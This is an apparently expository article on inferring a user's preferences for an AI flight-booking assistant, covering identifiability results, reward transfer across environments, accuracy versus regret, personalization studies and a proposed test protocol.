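Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an assistant can't work out from behaviour alone which choices were mistakes, however much data it has. They describe a person by a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and many different pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour.

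Suppose a user always books JetBlue. They may like JetBlue and choose well, dislike it and reliably choose the worst option for themselves, or have no preference and book it out of habit. All three explanations predict every booking equally well, so further bookings cannot show which is right.

The logit model has the same ambiguity. Weights of (2, −1) with β = 1 give the same probabilities as weights of (−2, 1) with β = −1. Modellers rule out the second reading by assuming that β is positive, so that people choose better options more often than worse ones. The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the data.

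Armstrong and Mindermann show that when several explanations fit a person's behaviour equally well, the usual rule of preferring the simplest doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. The absurd explanations are among the simplest, because a program that describes the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to specify that the person wants exactly what they do. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length. They argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account is probably longer because it has to specify when people make mistakes and how large those are. The whole result depends on using a programming language in which the basic operations are short.

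They conclude that any method needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People make such judgments about one another all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

A user's statements about their own mistakes help the assistant only if it assumes that people are usually sincere and somewhat reliable when they describe their own mistakes. Otherwise, whatever leads a user to make misleading bookings could also lead them to say misleading things. If the assistant makes that assumption, "I keep booking JetBlue, but I wish I wouldn't" is evidence that the bookings are a mistake. The statement can then separate what the user wants from what they tend to do, which no number of bookings could do alone.

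The assumption doesn't have to cover everything a person says. For example, a designer could trust a user's complaint about their own bookings more when the user repeats it on different days and in answer to differently worded questions. The assistant could also show the user its conclusion, such as "I'm treating your last three JetBlue bookings as exceptions", and let them change it.

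## Testing whether the inferred weights hold for new decisions

Weights that explain all of a user's past bookings can still lead an assistant to book the wrong flight next month. The new flights may differ in ways that the past choices didn't test, or the user's preferences may have changed. The risk depends on how much the new decision differs from the old ones.

| New decision | Example | What must stay the same |
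|---|---|---|
| New options, same features | Another JetBlue and Delta pair at similar fares | The weights, and how the recorded features go together with unrecorded ones such as legroom |
| New ranges or combinations | A $1,500 fare, or a JetBlue flight that is cheaper than Delta's | The value of each extra $100, and the value of JetBlue at any fare |
| New features | Fares that include a checked bag | The old weights, once the user also considers bags |
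| New domain | A hotel | The meaning and importance of shared features, such as price |
| Later date | Next year's holiday | The user's tastes, budget and circumstances |

Inferred weights can give wrong predictions even when the new options are similar to the old ones. If every JetBlue flight in the data had more legroom than the Delta flight, the JetBlue weight partly measures legroom. The assistant's predictions will be good until JetBlue uses a plane with less legroom. A simple sum of features may also predict poorly at higher fares, since $100 may matter less to someone already paying $1,500.

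A new feature has no weight until the assistant gets one from a prior or from the user, who might state a trade-off such as "I'd pay $50 for a checked bag". In a new domain, some weights have no counterpart, such as the weight on airline when the user is choosing a hotel. The price weight may not carry over either if an employer pays for flights but not for hotels.

### What choices leave unknown

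For choices between two options, a standard formula gives the information they contain about the weights. With β = 1, it is

I = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The sum runs over the choices, p is the probability of picking one of the two options, and d is the difference between their features. The outer product d dᵀ is a square table of the products of every pair of entries in d. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the earlier rule that a choice adds p(1 − p) to the precision when the options differ by one unit.

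In the two-flight example, d is (1, 1), because the JetBlue flight is one unit higher on both features. If H1 is true, p is 0.731 and each choice adds 0.197 to all four entries of the table. After 100 choices, the assistant can estimate the sum of the two weights with a standard deviation of about 0.23, but it can't distinguish weights of (2, −1) from (0, 1) or (5, −4), because each pair sums to 1.

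Without a prior, the assistant can predict a new choice only if it can build the new feature difference by adding, subtracting and rescaling differences it has already seen. If it has seen only (1, 1), it can't predict the choice between two JetBlue flights at $200 and $300, because they differ by (0, 1), which is not a multiple of (1, 1). If the user had also chosen between the airlines when JetBlue cost $200 more, the assistant would have seen (1, 2) and could subtract (1, 1) to get (0, 1).

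The assistant could then estimate the price weight without offering a choice between two JetBlue flights, but it would learn slowly. If H1 is true, 40 choices between JetBlue and Delta, half at each fare gap, measure the price weight about as precisely as 11 choices between two JetBlue flights whose fares differ by $100.

### How a statement can fill the gap

The table shows how likely the assistant thinks the user is to take the cheaper of the two JetBlue flights. Each figure is an average over the four hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

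| Evidence | Average price weight | Chance of taking the cheaper flight |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 0.558 |
| The click on the $300 JetBlue flight | −0.10 | 0.524 |
| The click and "the JetBlue one, please" (α = 0.5) | −0.19 | 0.544 |
| The click and "I do care what I pay" | −0.78 | 0.680 |

The click makes the prediction less certain, and the request for "the JetBlue one" undoes only part of this because it doesn't mention price. The remark about price moves the prediction most of the way to 0.731, the probability if the user's price weight were known to be −1. These figures depend on the made-up speaker probabilities from earlier sections.

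A statement about a trade-off can help even more. Suppose unlimited clicks on the original pair show that the two weights add up to 1, and the user accurately says they would pay up to $200 extra for JetBlue. The statement means the JetBlue weight is twice the size of the price weight, with the opposite sign. The clicks and the statement each leave infinitely many possible weights, but only a JetBlue weight of 2 and a price weight of −1 fit both.

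Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). If each of two data sources settles a question about a user's preferences that the other leaves open, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone. The result assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it. They also note that the sources they studied, such as demonstrations and comparisons, tend to leave the same questions open. They did not analyse language, which can refer to features that the user's choices never tested.

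### When a learned reward works in a new setting

Booking one flight is a single decision. In a sequence of decisions, an action is also valuable for what it leads to, and a learner can wrongly infer that the person enjoys the action itself.

Suppose a traveller always flies home through Chicago on flight 12 because the onward flight is cheap. A learner could give flight 12 a bonus of 5 points and subtract 5 points from every flight out of Chicago. Every complete route would keep its true total, so the learned reward would still fit all the traveller's bookings. If the airline then sends flight 12 to Denver, the bonus remains but the onward flight no longer subtracts 5 points. An assistant that follows the learned reward may then book flight 12 only because of the bonus.

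Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this problem with the formula

learned reward = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

Here r is the true reward for taking action a in situation s, T(s, a) is the situation that the action leads to, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The function Φ can assign any number to each situation. In the example, Φ is 5 for Chicago and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1. The added terms don't change the best behaviour as long as T stays the same, but they can change it when T changes.

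They solve this by making the learned reward depend only on the person's situation, not on the action they take. If the true reward also has this form and the environment meets a technical condition, the learned reward leads to the best behaviour however the effects of actions change. They also prove that only a reward of this form can work under every possible change. In their simulations, rewards restricted in this way still produced good or nearly good behaviour after the environment changed, while methods that did not address the problem failed. For a flight assistant, this is a reason to put weights on what the user gets, such as the arrival time, and not on habits such as taking flight 12.

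Observing the same person in different circumstances also helps. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how much of a reward remains undetermined after observing behaviour in one environment. With 10 situations and 3 possible actions in each, a reward consists of 30 numbers. The person's behaviour provides only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the three actions in each situation must add up to one. The other 10 could have any value.

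Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. They connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when policies change. A model that only describes current behaviour can therefore fail when circumstances change, even if it fits the data perfectly.

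Later work measures how different the environments must be. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares them by the angle between the sets of rewards that each could produce, and shows that a larger angle gives better transfer to a new environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which chooses the environments to observe, also distinguishes diverse environments, which allow broad transfer, from similar ones, which guarantee it only to similar settings.

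Inferred weights can also fail on new decisions when the probabilities of the outcomes change. Suppose a flight is late half the time, and the user values an on-time arrival at 2 and a late one at −4, for an average of −1. A reward with the two values swapped has the same average, so it explains the user's bookings equally well. If the airline becomes punctual 90% of the time, the flight's true value rises to 1.4, but the swapped reward gives −3.4.

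Skalse and colleagues prove that if a learned reward can depend on the outcome and the data reveal only such averages, the data do not constrain the expected reward wherever the probabilities have changed. A user who says "I hate delays" immediately rules out the swapped reward.

### Accuracy, distance and regret

A tester can judge an estimate by how many choices it predicts correctly, by how far its weights are from the true ones, or by regret, which is the value the user loses when the assistant acts on the estimate. These three measures can rank the same estimates differently.

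Suppose the user's true weights are 2 on JetBlue and −1 on each $100 of fare, so the user should take JetBlue whenever it costs less than $200 more than Delta. The test has ten choices between the two airlines. JetBlue costs $50 more in five of them, $180 more in four and $800 more in one.

| Estimated weights | Distance from true weights | Correct choices out of 10 | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
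| (4, −2) | 2.24 | 10 | $0 |
| (2, −0.2) | 0.80 | 9 | $60 |
| (1, −0.6) | 1.08 | 6 | $8 |

The weights (4, −2) are the farthest from the true ones but lead to the correct choice every time, because they have the right ratio. The weights (2, −0.2) are the closest and lead to only one mistake, but that mistake is paying $800 extra for something worth $200. The weights (1, −0.6) lead to the wrong choice in all four cases with a $180 gap, but each of these mistakes costs the user only $20.

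Rescaling all the weight vectors to the same length, as Abi Nader and colleagues did, changes the distances to 0, 0.36 and 0.08, which gives the same ranking as regret. But if every flight in the test were on JetBlue, all three estimates would pick the cheapest one and have zero regret, whatever their distance.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) makes this point in general. It proposes a distance called EPIC that puts an upper limit on regret, and notes that no distance can put a lower limit on regret in every environment, because in some environments all behaviour is equally good. *STARC* (2023) argues that a useful upper limit would compare regret with the total reward available, which EPIC's does not.

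A near miss also lowers accuracy as much as a bad mistake does. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked at the cases in which two fine-tuned models disagreed with the ideal Bayesian assistant. The model trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations gave an average probability of 52% to that assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The model trained on users' true favourites gave them 48% and 26%, so its mistakes were probably more serious as well as more frequent.

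Overconfidence shows up in log-loss but not in regret. When JetBlue costs $50 more, the true weights give the user an 82% chance of taking it, while the weights (4, −2) give 95%. An assistant that used (4, −2) and asked the user only when it was unsure would ask too rarely.

A good score on typical flights doesn't guarantee low regret once the assistant starts choosing flights. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) proves that a low enough test error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow large regret. This happens mainly because optimising a learned reward leads to situations that were rare in the data. An assistant that searches thousands of flights for the highest estimated utility will tend to pick ones it overrates, so a test should include the flights the assistant would pick as well as those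 the user saw.

### Transferring the skill of inference

FlightPref and Masked IRL tested their estimates on new options with familiar features. Qiu and colleagues trained language models on flight choices and tested them on other tasks. The hotel task used four features: distance to the centre, price, rating and amenities. The shopping task used real product descriptions and goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B after five rounds with simulated users.

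| Task | No extra training (%) | Trained on users' true favourites (%) | Trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Hotels | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Shopping | 54 | 61 | 73 |

Two other small models showed the same pattern. Training on the ideal assistant's recommendations also helped when flights had two to eight features, including new ones such as the number of checked bags, instead of the four used in training.

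These results show that a model can learn how to infer preferences on one task and use that skill on another, but not that one person's weights carry over between tasks. In every test, the assistant learned a new user's preferences from choices in the same task. It never had to recommend a hotel to someone whose flight choices it had seen. Qiu and colleagues also gave the assistants only choices, so their experiments don't test whether a user's words would help the weights carry over.

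In the experiment with 500 human users, language models without extra training did well from the start but didn't improve as they saw more choices. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to common tastes, such as a preference for cheaper flights. An assistant can therefore have high held-out accuracy without learning anything about the individual, so a test needs a good baseline.

A test can also examine the model's beliefs about the user separately from its recommendations. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, then computed the best flight from those ratings. This was generally more accurate than asking the models for a flight directly. The ratings are also easier to carry over to a new task than a recommendation.

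What a user says can be turned into rules that apply to new decisions. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that asks a user a few questions, writes down rules such as "Always serve drinks cold", and applies them to new requests. On three datasets of ambiguous requests, CLIPR picked the user's preferred action 83%, 48% and 67% of the time. A language model given example requests and their correct answers in its prompt scored 83%, 38% and 27%.

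In this comparison, words did better on two of the three datasets, but CLIPR also received feedback on its decisions and could revise its rules. It accepts a revision only if the new rules do at least as well on the decisions made since the last change. CLIPR assumes that a user's tastes don't change. An assistant could check new weights in the same way, but the check would make it slower to adjust when tastes really do change.

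### How much personal information adds

Chen and colleagues tested how well personal information predicts a person's ratings in conversations not used to estimate the weights. Their baseline model, which used the same weights for everyone, correctly predicted the better-rated of two answers 65.8% of the time. The table shows the results of adding information about the person.

| Added to the shared model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
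|---|---|
| Requests about answers in other conversations, such as for shorter ones | +0.13 |
| Personal liking for particular language models | +0.13 |
| Stated priorities, combined with other people's impressions of each model | +0.02 |
| Personal weights learned from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |

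By comparison, a more flexible shared model added 1.11 points over the shared linear model without using any personal information. Of the personal sources, only the requests had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero (0.02 to 0.24), and Chen and colleagues didn't correct that interval for their twelve comparisons.

Most participants had too few conversations for reliable personal weights, so the small gains don't mean that people want the same things. Personal weights slightly improved predictions of the ratings but not the ranking of answers. For a flight assistant, the lesson is to build a good population prior first and measure personal learning against it.

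Chen and colleagues also ran a stricter test that used only conversations from before the one they were predicting. A real assistant has only earlier conversations to learn from, whereas a random split can include later ones. The gains were again small and did not clearly increase with the number of earlier conversations.

### Preferences after two years

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 participants from the same dataset about two years later. They showed participants their own 2023 statements about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. Almost half edited their statements, but most edits were small. The statements stayed this stable even though daily use of language models in the group had risen from 5% to 32%. But people may agree with their own earlier words without acting on them, so the result is better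 evidence that statements are stable than that weights are.

The experiment also tested whether participants' ratings from 2023 were still useful. Participants talked to four models without knowing which was which: a standard Llama model, a version trained on everyone's 2023 ratings, a version that also learned from the participant's own ratings, and a model with a description of the participant in its prompt. On a 100-point scale, the version that also learned from the participant's own ratings scored 5.8 points higher than the standard model, and the version trained on everyone's ratings scored 4.3 points higher. Participants' own old ratings therefore still helped slightly, but most of the gain came from other people's ratings.

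The model with the description scored 3.6 points lower than the standard one. This is weak evidence against using descriptions, because some contained only demographics, and the model with the description was less preferred largely because its answers were shorter.

One of the four conversation topics, emotional wellbeing, was not in the 2023 data. The trained models' advantage on this topic was not significantly different from their advantage on the other three. But since most of that advantage was shared by everyone, the result is only weak evidence of whether individual weights transfer.

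In the same study, people's ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on the favourite model only 69% of the time, so no assistant should be expected to reach 100%. Simulated users were also a poor substitute for individuals. When GPT-4o played each participant, it reproduced the overall ranking of the models almost exactly. But it identified the participant's own favourite only 40% of the time when it read the real conversations and 32% when it held conversations itself, compared with 25% by chance.

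### From one domain to another

A direct test of transfer would be to infer a person's preferences from their choices in one part of life and use them to predict their choices in another. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes close. The researchers collected 28 to 44 days of activity logs from 42 people, who also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences in eight areas, such as food and shopping. In one test, a language model answers questions about food after the researchers remove all food events from the log. If it still does well, events from other areas must contain useful evidence. In another test, the model is given only events from one area.

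Zhang and colleagues describe the transfer they found as uneven and sometimes noisy. Even with the full log, the best of 54 models answered only 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% by chance. The best score was 73% when the models also had a description of the person and a vague summary of their survey answers.

They also found that the logs helped more than the personal descriptions. This is not a clean comparison of choices and words, because about half of the events were synthetic and the researchers had designed many of them to reflect the person's survey answers.

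Transfer seems to work best between domains that share features. *MemoryCD* (2026) used people's histories with some kinds of product to predict their preferences for others. A history with electronics reduced GPT-5's average error on home and kitchen products from 0.43 to 0.30, probably because brand and durability matter for both. A history with books hardly helped.

*PACIFIC* (2026) found a similar pattern with personality traits. Preferences from other domains raised accuracy from 46% to 83% when they reflected the same trait as the question, but adding unrelated preferences lowered it. An assistant should therefore carry over only the relevant evidence, not everything it knows about the user.

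Training can reduce the drop in performance between familiar and unseen domains but hasn't removed it. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) trains a model to adapt to a user from five examples. This cut the drop by 48%, to about 6 percentage points. None of these studies estimates explicit weights from a person's words and choices in one domain and then measures regret in another, so a builder who needs this result would have to run the test.

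### A test protocol

The following test is for a flight assistant that may later book hotels. It needs about 220 users, for reasons given in step 6.

1. Ask each user for two or three trade-offs, such as how much they would pay to avoid a stop. Then have them make 20 real or realistic choices between flights, and save anything they say about them. Collect all of this before the test choices, so that users can't adjust their statements to fit.

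2. Compute the information matrix for each user's 20 choices and list the comparisons that these choices can't predict. Include some of them in the test. If a user has only chosen between JetBlue and Delta at one fare gap, for example, offer two JetBlue flights at different fares. Statements should help most in these cases.

3. Give each user ten test choices: two with similar flights, two with unusual fares or combinations, two with a new feature such as a checked bag, two between hotels, and two between similar flights three months later. Report the results for each kind separately, because an average could hide a complete failure with hotels.

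4. Fix all the settings before looking at the test choices, then compare five sets of weights for each user: the population average, and estimates from choices alone, words alone, both together, and the user's choices with another user's words. If another user's words help just as much, the assistant has learned what people generally want and not what this user wants.

5. Score each estimate by accuracy, log-loss and regret. Nobody knows a real user's true utilities, but the tester can approximate regret by asking. When the assistant picks a different flight from the user, ask how much cheaper its flight would have to be for the user to accept it. Repeat a few of the test choices a week later to see how often users agree with themselves.

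6. Collect enough choices to detect a realistic difference. If two estimates disagree on a quarter of the choices, as the agents in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment did, it takes about 2,200 test choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. This is ten choices from each of 220 users, or more if one user's results tend to be similar. A separate conclusion about hotels would need about 2,200 hotel choices.

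7. Set a limit on average regret, such as $10 per booking, and let the assistant book without asking only for the kinds of decision that stay below it. Check the largest losses too, since an average of $8 could come from one $800 mistake in a hundred bookings. For the other kinds of decision, have the assistant propose an option and ask, then add the user's answer to the data for the next test.
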